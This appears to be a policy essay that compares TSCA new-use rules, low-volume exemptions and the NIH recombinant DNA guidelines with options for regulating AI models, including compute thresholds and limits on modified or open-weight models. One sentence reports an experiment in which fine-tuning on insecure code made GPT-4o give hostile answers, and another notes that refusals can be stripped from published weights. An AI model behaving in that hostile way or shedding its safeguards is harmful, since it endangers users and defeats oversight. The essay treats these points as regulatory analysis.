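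Judge Wilson relied partly on the wording of section 5, which requires notice "before" manufacture and lists factors that refer to "projected" volumes and "reasonably anticipated" methods. Those terms make little sense for a process already 40 years old. He also pointed to section 6 of TSCA, which covers all chemicals but makes EPA weigh the costs of a restriction. If EPA could call any newly discovered use "new", it could avoid that duty. He also thought it unfair to punish Inhance for not reporting an existing use that it had no reason to think the rule covered. One of the three judges agreed with the result but did not join this reasoning.

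The reading is natural, but it awkwardly means that the process escaped section 5 because nobody had tested the containers in time. Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?* says that companies used to bear much of the burden of making sure EPA knew about existing uses before it finished a SNUR, and that the ruling moves some of that burden to EPA. The firm represented Inhance, but its description of the change seems fair. EPA now has more reason to search for existing uses before it writes a rule.

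EPA can still act against the process under section 6, as even Inhance conceded, according to Goldberg Segalla's *Fifth Circuit Tells EPA 40-Year-Old Fluorination Process Isn’t New*, but that route is much harder. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's section 6 rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the risk finding behind it, National Law Review reports.

A rule for new uses therefore cannot cover a use that has already begun. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, it would not have covered the Nafion area at Fayetteville Works either, because that area had been releasing GenX since 1980. An AI regulator would face this problem much sooner, because people can find thousands of uses for a popular model in its first week, so the regulator would need its list of significant new uses ready on the day of release.

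### A new-use rule for an AI model

Suppose a developer wants to release a model as a programming assistant. The model can edit files inside a sealed test environment, must ask for approval after 30 minutes, and refuses to write code for breaking into other people's computers. A new-use rule could work as follows:

1. Before release, the developer describes these conditions to the regulator and reports how it tested the model under them.
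2. The regulator lists the changes that would make those tests a poor guide to the model's risks.
3. The developer releases the model, and anyone may use it under the original conditions.
4. A company that wants to make a listed change sends a notice with its test results.
5. The regulator allows the change, allows it with restrictions, or refuses it.

The list might look like this:

| Change | Example that needs notice | Example that does not | Who gives notice |
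|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | The model can send commands to outside networks | The model gets a calculator | The company that connects the tool |
| More autonomy | The model works for eight hours without approval | The model finishes the same 30-minute jobs faster | The company that raises the limit |
| New domain | The model controls valves at a waterworks | The model drafts the waterworks' letters | The company that builds the control system |
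| Fine-tune | The model learns from a collection of working cyberattacks | The model learns a firm's house style | The company that does the training |

TSCA's factors carry over fairly well to AI models. The number of users and running copies corresponds to production volume. A connection to outside networks changes the type of exposure, and an eight-hour run increases its duration. How a company stores and shares the weights corresponds to distribution.

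Fine-tuning is the most difficult case, because a description of the training data may not reveal its effects. In the GPT-4o experiment, training on insecure code made the model give hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The regulator could require a short standard test after ordinary fine-tuning, and a notice only if the results changed by more than a set amount.

While the regulator reviews a notice, the original product should stay on sale with the new feature switched off. Ninety days is a long wait in a market where developers release new models every few months, so a 30-day review might be more realistic. The company could run a small trial with identified customers during the review, and if the regulator misses its deadline, the feature should stay limited to that trial. The list of uses that require a notice should be short, because a regulator that had to review every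 new plug-in would soon have a backlog like EPA's and could review few of them properly.

The SNUR's power to cover other makers has a narrower use in AI. P-23-16 is the same molecule whoever makes it, so one company's terms suit every maker. A model's weights are also the same whichever cloud company hosts them, so each host should have to follow the developer's conditions. But a rival's model with similar test scores has different weights and needs its own review.

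### What current law does about modified models

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider, with its own legal duties, if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations in training), the company would have to use more than 10^25. The Commission expected few modifications to meet this test at first.

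The test is easy to apply, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is the wrong measure for identifying significant new uses. Training GPT-4o on the 6,000 examples that altered it took a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it originally. Connecting a model to a hospital's medication pumps requires no training, so the company that built the hospital system would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, although other parts of the AI Act may cover the finished system.

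The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a SNUR. Signatories promise to update their report on a model when its abilities or circumstances change enough to undermine their earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing time for each answer. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment before offering the changed model to customers. This trigger is sensible because it covers tools as well as training, but the developer still decides whether a change is large enough to require an update.

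California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The Act does not define that phrase, but requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a change is substantial. This avoids a technical definition that would soon be out of date. However, two developers could make the same change and only one publish a report, whereas a SNUR would set the same limit for both.

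### Limited access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI already restricts one dangerous function in roughly the way a new-use rule would. In September 2026 it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes plans to widen access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak programme.

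The arrangement lets most customers use the model for ordinary work while OpenAI learns from a smaller group. It also shows that a model can be acceptable only with a filter. A new-use rule should therefore treat removing a filter as a new use, even if nothing else about the model changes.

Unlike a company subject to a SNUR, OpenAI reviews its own decision. It chooses the testers, judges the results and can admit the next group when it likes. Under a new-use rule, it would have to notify a regulator before each expansion and report what it had learned from the previous group, including any misuse. The same terms would apply to any cloud company that hosted Astra.

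### Fast users, endless uses and published weights

Critics could object that people discover new uses for a model within hours. Someone who finds a way to plan a fraud with a chatbot has already started the new use by the time anyone could send a notice. A new-use rule can't prevent this, and asking every user to file a form would be absurd. The rule can cover only the settings that a company controls, such as tools, time limits and filters. Testing before release has to cover what users might do within those settings.

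Unlike a chemical manufacturer, a company that hosts its own model can monitor use and switch off a function for everyone the same afternoon, whereas solvent K would already be on shelves in hundreds of workshops. But the regulator would need a separate power to order a shutoff, because the use would no longer be new. If Congress wrote such a law, it should explicitly allow the regulator to review a use discovered late. To address Judge Wilson's concern about fairness, the law could give companies time to comply and exempt them from penalties for uses they could not have known about.

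Regulators also cannot list everything a general-purpose model might do. EPA's nanotube rule partly solves this problem by naming the permitted use and requiring notice for any use "other than as an additive used in battery manufacture." That works for a product with one known purpose. For a general-purpose model, a permitted use such as "office work" would allow almost anything, while a precise list would forbid thousands of harmless jobs. The P-23-16 rule is a better guide because its limits on concentration and river pollution apply whatever product the chemical goes into. A limit on how long a model may act without approval would likewise apply whether the model was booking flights or testing a bank's security, though it would not cover a danger that arose within the limit.

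Published weights are the hardest case for a new-use rule, because anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals, add tools and run the model on rented computers. The rule would still bind companies that sold modified versions or hosted them for others, and those companies probably serve most users, but it would do little about a criminal group with its own copy. A regulator can delay such a group only before the developer publishes the weights, so publication should itself be listed as a significant new use. When reviewing a notice of planned publication, the regulator should test the model with its refusals removed and with tools it did not have when the developer first offered it as a hosted service.

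## Production-volume exemptions and compute thresholds

If solvent K's maker planned to sell 8 tonnes a year instead of 60, it could ask EPA for a shorter review. TSCA lets EPA exempt a new chemical from all or part of the usual process if it determines that the chemical "will not present an unreasonable risk". EPA has written exemptions for chemicals made in small amounts, chemicals released in very small amounts, and certain kinds of large molecule. AI laws set compute thresholds for a similar purpose. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer takes on extra duties.

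### The low-volume exemption

A company can apply for a low-volume exemption (LVE) if it will make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year. The current regulation, *Premanufacture Notification Exemptions* (eCFR), requires it to send EPA a notice at least 30 days before it starts, with much the same information as a premanufacture notice (PMN). Companies could previously start after 30 days if EPA had not acted. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) ended that, and they must now wait for approval. EPA's reviews were still taking longer than 30 days in 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

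The company can leave out details of worker exposure and releases if it does not have them, but EPA will then assume exposures higher than anyone is likely to experience. EPA also assumes that the company will make the full 10,000 kilograms unless it commits to less. Once EPA approves the exemption, the company must keep to the uses and protective controls it described, and it must tell its industrial customers about those limits. If it learns that a customer is ignoring them, it must stop supplying that customer unless it promptly gets a written promise to comply. After a second violation, it must stop supplying the customer and report the customer to EPA.

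EPA refuses an exemption if the chemical, or anything it is likely to break down into, may cause serious harm to health or significant harm to the environment under the expected conditions of use. It also refuses if it cannot resolve a question about toxicity or exposure within 30 days, since it cannot order tests or impose a section 5(e) order on an LVE applicant. Solvent K might well be refused because its chemical relative damaged rats' kidneys, and its maker would then have to submit a full PMN, even for 8 tonnes.

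The limit applies to each company, so ten companies could in principle together make 100 tonnes of the same chemical. EPA therefore considers the combined volume when a second company applies. If the total would be too high, federal regulations require the first company either to certify that it has started production or will do so within a year, or to give up its exemption.

### Why small volumes get less scrutiny

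The exemption began in 1985 with a limit of 1,000 kilograms. EPA (1995) raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms, reasoning that people and the environment generally have less contact with a chemical made in small amounts, so it generally poses less risk. By then, EPA had reviewed more than 25,000 new chemicals and found that very few of those made in quantities of 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms were significantly riskier than the ones it already exempted. EPA had also explained in proposing the change that its reviewers had become faster at finding analogues, because computers could search for tested chemicals that shared a reactive part with the new one.

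EPA estimates that a company will pay about $61,000 more if it has to submit a premanufacture notice for a PFAS instead of a low volume exemption notice. If a company made 1,000 kilograms of a specialist dye a year and earned a profit of $20 per kilogram, it would need about three years to cover that extra cost. Many such products would never reach the market, and the public would gain little from the requirement if most of them were harmless.

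### Low releases, polymers and research

EPA admitted in 1995 that production volume was "only an indirect indicator of exposures and releases". Using 50 tonnes of a chemical in sealed equipment can release less than using 5 tonnes as a spray, nearly all of which goes into the air. EPA therefore created a second exemption, for low releases and exposures, which has no volume limit. To qualify, a company must protect its workers from skin contact and inhalation, keep the chemical off consumers' skin, and keep its concentration in rivers to 1 part per billion or less. The exemption also limits the amount a person could swallow in drinking water to 1 milligram a year.

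Even this exemption is generous in places. It allows an incinerator to add up to 1 microgram of the chemical to each cubic metre of air, averaged over a year. Under the regulation's formula, a plant could release about 103 tonnes a year and stay within that limit, though EPA can require lower releases if it has concerns about a chemical.

The polymer exemption depends on the molecule's properties rather than production volume, so a company can make thousands of tonnes of a polymer that qualifies. Polymers are long chains of repeating units, and many are too large to pass easily into living cells. A polymer can qualify if its average molecular weight is at least 1,000, few of its molecules are much smaller, and it has few reactive groups. Polymers that are likely to break down do not qualify, nor do many that carry a positive charge. According to EPA's *Polymer Exemption for New Chemicals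 under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, the company sends no notice before it starts production. It checks the criteria itself, keeps records, and reports each year how many exempt polymers it has begun to make.

EPA could be this lenient because it had spent 15 years assessing the hazards of new polymers before it revised the criteria (EPA 1995). It still had to correct the criteria in 2010, when it removed many fluorinated polymers from the exemption because it could no longer conclude that they would not present an unreasonable risk.

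The research exemption, which covered solvent K's first few litres, has no fixed weight limit, but the quantity can't exceed what the research reasonably needs. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn those involved of any risks it knows about.

### REACH's tonnage bands

The EU has no single cut-off between a short review and a full one. REACH instead adds studies in bands.

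| Tonnes per year | Main studies added at this level |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | None, because the company does not have to register |
| 1 to 10 | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, genetic damage in bacteria, a single swallowed dose, water fleas, algae |
| 10 to 100 | 28 days of repeated doses, a first screen for effects on reproduction, short-term toxicity to fish |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90 days of repeated doses, effects on unborn animals, long-term toxicity to fish and water fleas |
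| Over 1,000 | Fuller studies of reproduction and development, and sometimes a cancer study |

The bands keep the cost of testing roughly in proportion to sales and avoid a sudden jump from almost no evidence to a full dossier. But a company that makes 9 tonnes of a highly toxic chemical can have to submit fewer studies than one that makes 90 tonnes of a mildly toxic one. The EU partly addresses this with a separate authorisation duty for substances of very high concern, which has no general minimum tonnage.

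### When a small amount is too much

A yearly limit works best for chemicals that break down quickly. Suppose a factory releases 100 kilograms a year into a lake that has no outlet. If half of the chemical breaks down every week, the lake will never hold more than about 3 kilograms. If half of it takes 50 years to break down, the same yearly release will leave about 1,750 kilograms in the lake after 20 years.

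A limit in kilograms is also a poor measure of danger because chemicals differ so much in potency. In EPA's fish data, endrin is roughly 100,000 times as lethal as phenyl glycidyl ether, so about 95 grams of endrin could bring as much water to a lethal concentration as 10,000 kilograms of phenyl glycidyl ether.

EPA's 2024 rule barred all new PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals, from the low-volume and low-release exemptions, without claiming that every PFAS was dangerous. Since 2021, EPA had received eight low-volume exemption applications for PFAS and denied them all, because it had found risks or could not resolve its doubts within 30 days. It expected the same outcome in most future cases.

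The other group is PBTs, chemicals that persist in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic. EPA refuses an exemption if it expects a PBT to reach the environment and expose people or wildlife to a potentially unreasonable degree. It said it would turn down most applications but might approve one for a PBT used in a closed system to make semiconductors.

Alaska Community Action on Toxics and the Environmental Defense Fund argued that EPA should have barred PBTs outright. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected their challenge on 26 August 2026 in *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges pointed out that TSCA lets EPA exempt "any new chemical substance" when a company applies, and PBTs are chemical substances. They also found it reasonable for EPA to avoid a total ban on chemicals that nobody had yet invented.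 They rejected a separate complaint from the United Auto Workers seeking changes to section 5(e) orders, because EPA's proposal had not dealt with those orders. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, though an article in National Law Review describes it as a useful sign of how judges view EPA's discretion.

The court decided only that EPA may review PBTs case by case. A better argument for the policy is that EPA can recognise a PFAS immediately from its structure, but must assess a chemical to tell whether it is a PBT. A ban on PBTs would save reviewers little work because they would still have to decide which chemicals it covered. AI regulators face a similar choice, since they can learn a model's training compute from a short form but must test the model to find out whether it is dangerous.

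### The thresholds in AI law

The EU's AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act set theirs at 10^26 FLOP and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Developers can estimate a model's training computation (C) from its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in its training data (D):

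C = 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion by 15.6 trillion gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), which is well above the EU's threshold and well below the American one.

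President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The lower threshold was a sensible allowance for potency, since a fairly small model that specialises in biology might be dangerous in ways that a chatbot of the same size is not.

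*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of SB 1047, California's failed 2024 AI bill. The first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or any model that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024, so it would have covered smaller models as they improved. The final version covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, more large models would have fallen below the cost threshold and been exempt.

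### Computation and production volume measure different things

Production-volume limits for chemicals and compute thresholds for AI models track different parts of risk. Production volume is a rough measure of exposure, since a solvent is equally toxic per gram whether a company makes a spoonful or a tonne. Training compute is a rough measure of capability, which is closer to hazard. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP will usually be able to do more than one trained with 10^24, even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

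The AI counterpart of production volume is the scale of deployment, which a compute threshold doesn't measure. Suppose one developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 200 million people ask it for medical advice. Another trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and gives it to 50 researchers. Both thresholds cover only the second model, although a small flaw in the first could hurt far more people.

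The threshold can still make sense if lawmakers mainly fear that a model could help someone build a weapon. One user may be enough for that, so capability is the right thing to look for. But lawmakers cannot justify the threshold by saying that chemical law also exempts small producers, because a model below the threshold may have an enormous number of users.

Current law partly accounts for deployment. The European Commission considers the number of users, among other factors, when it decides whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The American revenue test is cruder. It reduces the burden on small companies, as the LVE does, but a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a very capable model and still have little revenue.

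### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take a ninth as much in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^24. A developer could then build an equally capable model and stay far below the EU's threshold.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over two years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 3 at the slow end of that range and about 28 at the fast end.

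| Time to halve | Gain per year | Computation needed after two years to match a 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^23 |

The middle row is close to the difference between two real models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released 21 months later, outperformed the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a sixth of GPT-4's total, an efficiency gain of roughly 2.9 times a year.

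More recently, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important algorithmic improvements save much more computation in large models than in small ones, and concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people assumed. If so, a threshold may become outdated more slowly for small developers than the table suggests.

EPA could raise its production-volume limit tenfold in 1995 because a kilogram of a given chemical was no more dangerous than it had been in 1985. An AI regulator, by contrast, would have to lower its compute threshold every year or two to keep covering the same capabilities, and each cut would bring in more small developers.

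A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because the largest developers keep using more computation. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a dangerous model would no longer be covered once much larger models appeared, even though it had not become any safer.

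### Capability that the threshold does not count

A developer can also use distillation to copy skills from a large model to a small one. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples produced with its much larger models. The small model then solved 72.6% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model reached only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model saw each one twice, distillation took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

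Reinforcement learning makes the formula less reliable, because the model generates many attempts at each problem and the developer may train on only some of them. It also weakens the link between total computation and ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning. SB 53 does count computation used for reinforcement learning and other later training.

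No training threshold counts the computation a model uses while it answers. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles and, with no further training, 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. A customer with a large budget may therefore bring out abilities that the model's developer never saw in cheaper tests.

### A first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these weaknesses. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and Winter (2025) defend them as a first filter that identifies models worth examining, with later decisions based on other evidence. A threshold costs almost nothing to apply, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that training computation is easier to verify and harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Regulators can also apply a threshold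 before a model is built, when its capabilities cannot yet be tested.

Critics reply that compute thresholds measure the wrong thing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the largest developers as companies, using a measure such as their annual spending on AI research. This would cover a regulated company's distilled models, small experiments and unreleased systems. Like a compute threshold, it would miss a small company that distilled a dangerous skill from another developer's model.

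The supporters are right about the first step, but a filter's value also depends on how the rules treat what it lets through. EPA reviews each chemical before granting a low volume exemption (LVE), and it denies the exemption if it finds a serious hazard. Under the American state laws, a developer whose models all stay below 10^26 FLOP has no obligations, however capable the models are. A rule closer to the LVE would require developers to submit a short notice for smaller models above some modest size, with the results of a few tests for dangerous skills. A model with a bad result would go to full review regardless of its training compute.

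Deployment needs its own trigger for evaluation, and the GenX order suggests one. Under that order, DuPont had to finish certain studies before its production passed set limits. An AI developer could likewise launch a smaller model after filing a short notice, but have to complete a fuller evaluation before the model reached, say, 10 million users or began to run for hours without supervision. The developer could easily track those numbers after launch, though it would not know them before training.

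## The recombinant DNA guidelines

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment. Grace (2015) tells the story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a history written for an AI safety institute.

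At the time, nobody had seen recombinant DNA harm anyone, and there was no standard test for whether it could, as there was for solvent K. The question became urgent a year later, when Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him speak asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy set up a committee under Berg.

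### The pause and the Asilomar conference

The committee replied in July 1974 with an open letter in *Science*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. They asked for caution, but not a pause, with DNA from animals.

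The letter stated that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It therefore asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to oversee experiments measuring the hazards and write rules for laboratories. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had a purpose and a rough end date from the start. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause.

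About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that most of the research should resume behind barriers, which should be strongest at the beginning. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out the main principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first" and expected to revise them in both directions. Grace reports that James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the statement.

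### Matching containment to a guess

In June 1976, NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines that set four levels of physical containment. A P1 laboratory was an ordinary room with open benches. P2 rules limited access and required safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of airborne spray. A P3 laboratory stood apart from public areas, drew air inwards and confined all work with open vessels to cabinets. A P4 laboratory was a sealed facility of the kind built for the most dangerous known germs, with airlocks, showers and treatment of its air and waste.

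The second barrier was the bacterium itself. Researchers had to use K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades and did not usually settle in the human gut. Ordinary K-12 counted as EK1. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain until the inserted DNA had no more than a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. If someone spilled 10 millilitres of dense culture containing about 10 billion bacteria, at most about 100 would be expected to survive. EK3 required further tests to confirm the weakness, and no EK3 strain existed yet.

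The required combination depended largely on where the inserted DNA came from:

| Source of the DNA put into K-12 | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that do not | P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1 |
| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates that make a potent toxin | P3 with EK2 |
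| Monkeys, apes and humans | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft environmental statement published with the rules, gives two reasons for ranking DNA by how closely its source is related to humans. Bacteria might start making a hormone or enzyme that also acts in the human body, and tissue from a closely related species might contain viruses that can infect people. Researchers could move to a lower containment level once they had purified a piece of DNA and shown it to be free of harmful genes.

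These arguments were reasonable, but the containment levels look more precise than they were. NIH's advisers, for example, disagreed about whether DNA from the embryos of cold-blooded vertebrates needed only EK1, and settled it by a vote of 8 to 4. The Congressional Research Service (1982) later wrote, accurately, that Asilomar had assigned containment by "perceived hypothetical risk".

NIH completely barred researchers from using genes for potent toxins or DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, spreading drug resistance to microbes that did not acquire it naturally, and releasing recombinant organisms outdoors. Researchers needed special permission to grow more than 10 litres of a culture that made a harmful product.

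The rest of the guidelines relied on two judgements, that the organisms probably would not escape and that they probably would do little damage if they did. Foreign DNA generally slows a bacterium's growth. NIH calculated that a strain growing 10% more slowly than its natural competitors would fall from 90% of a population to one in a million within 207 generations, or about nine days at one generation an hour. A gene for antibiotic resistance could reverse that disadvantage in a patient taking the antibiotic, which helps explain why the 1974 letter singled out such genes.

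The rules applied only to research that NIH supported, and the penalty for breaking them was losing the grant. Companies could follow them voluntarily. NIH considered asking for legislation but noted that a statute would be slow to pass and hard to change, while containment rules "will surely require timely revision".

### How the rules loosened

The first large revision took effect in January 1979. NIH exempted several classes of experiment, lowered the containment required for many others, gave local committees more decisions and added members of the public to its national committee. In 1980 it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest containment level, and soon afterwards exempted most of that work. In 1982 NIH replaced its bans with a requirement for special approval. That year its advisers considered making the whole system voluntary but decided against it.

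NIH had meanwhile commissioned the experiments the 1974 letter had asked for. Some tested whether K-12 could establish itself in the gut, and it generally could not. In 1977 a workshop of infectious disease specialists concluded that inserting DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. In the best-known study, NIH scientists working under the strictest containment put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and exposed mice to the bacteria. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Some forms of the recombinant DNA infected mice when injected, but far less efficiently than the virus itself.

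The experiment was well chosen because it tested the scenario that had made Berg stop in 1972, using a virus that would be easy to detect in mice if it infected them. But it tested only one virus in one weakened host. Critics said at the time that NIH was drawing broad conclusions from it, and that the infections after injection were not entirely reassuring.

Basic research also changed regulators' minds. In 1977 biologists discovered that the genes of animals and plants are interrupted by long sequences that bacteria cannot remove. An animal gene copied straight from a chromosome was therefore unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*. This weakened one of NIH's two reasons for ranking DNA by how closely its source was related to humans. Scientists had also found more evidence that DNA moves between species in nature.

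They had other motives for calling the risk small. Several bills in Congress would have created a stricter and more permanent system, and companies hoped to sell human insulin made by bacteria. The evidence mostly supported the same conclusion, so it is hard to tell how quickly NIH would have acted on the evidence alone.

### Biosafety committees today

The guidelines still exist, and institutional biosafety committees at universities and hospitals do most of the work of applying them. A few experiments, such as those that could make a disease harder to treat by spreading drug resistance, need approval from both NIH and the committee. Many others need the committee's approval before they start. For a lower tier, researchers may begin as soon as they notify the committee. A large share of routine work is exempt.

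The January minutes of Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2026) show the lower tier in practice. The committee approved one low-risk project without changes. It approved another, on plant genetics, with edits, asking the researcher to explain the project's purpose and add information on the possible release of engineered rice. These requests are modest, but the committee members know the laboratory and can check the answers.

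NIH has continued to loosen some rules and tighten others. In 2019 it ended its own review of individual human gene-transfer trials because other bodies already examined them. In 2024 it set minimum containment requirements for organisms with gene drives, which spread an inherited trait through a population faster than normal inheritance. Since June 2025, committees have had to publish their minutes, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

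A larger change may follow. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed to replace the guidelines with a policy that covers natural pathogens and toxins as well as engineered organisms. It would drop engineered plants. The draft has three tiers:

| Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|
| NIH and the local committee | A newly discovered microbe with no recommended containment level |
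| The full local committee | Most work with dangerous natural pathogens |
| One member or a small group from the committee | Work with well-studied cell lines |

Under the draft rules, committees would need at least two members from outside the institution. They would have to tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours and eventually publish reports of minor ones too. Institutions could also send confidential reports of near misses to a new national data centre, and NIH promises not to use these reports against their funding unless an infection or an environmental release occurred. According to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026), committees now need NIH's permission to lower containment for any project. Under the draft, they could decide for themselves when the agent poses only a moderate risk.

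Comments closed on 19 October. Under NIH's timetable (2026), the final policy was due in the autumn, and the new rules would take effect six months after publication. They would apply to all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, but a private company without such funding would still not have to follow them.

### Was the caution worth it?

The strict pause lasted about seven months and covered a small part of biology. The guidelines slowed research more, because some experiments had to wait years for a weakened strain or a place in a P4 laboratory. But NIH could lower a containment level without asking Congress, and it did so repeatedly. Bacterial insulin still reached patients in 1982. The delays were fairly small for a precaution against a hazard that might have spread without limit.

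Watson soon came to regard the fears as exaggerated, and later evidence mostly supports him. Part of the problem was a lack of relevant expertise. Grace observes that assessing the risks required specialists in bacteria, viruses and epidemics, and that the scientists at Asilomar probably lacked some of these skills. The conference statement acknowledged that molecular biologists did not normally study how bacteria survive in the wild. When such specialists became more involved, they were often less worried. Involving them earlier might have avoided several years of delay, though it would not have supplied the missing experiments.

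Critics also object to the choice of questions at Asilomar, where the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that the conference let the people developing a technology define its risks as technical, which left the public to react to decisions already made. They make the same criticism of the Asilomar AI Principles, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute drew up in 2017 at an invitation-only meeting in the same place.

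The narrow agenda helped the scientists reach agreement in four days, and Berg has credited it with the conference's success. But the public proved able to handle the subject. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the work and appointed a panel of residents with no background in the field. After months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards than NIH required. Leaving weapons off the agenda was more serious, because physical containment does not stop a researcher who intends to cause harm. Governments later had to write separate policies for dangerous pathogen research.

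### What an absence of accidents proves

No epidemic has been traced to the kinds of experiment that worried scientists in 1974. This may be because the P3 rooms and weakened bacteria worked, or because the experiments posed little danger in the first place.

The record of recombinant DNA experiments before 1979 cannot rule out rare accidents. If laboratories run 300 experiments without an accident, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 1%. Even a rate below 1% could be too high if a single accident could start an epidemic.

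What happened after NIH lowered the containment levels is much better evidence. Researchers ran vastly more experiments with far weaker barriers. If the earlier barriers had been preventing disasters, some should have followed. NIH had also acknowledged in 1976 that its middle containment levels reduced laboratory infections with known germs but did not eliminate them. If ordinary recombinant bacteria had been as dangerous as those germs, some laboratory workers would probably have fallen ill.

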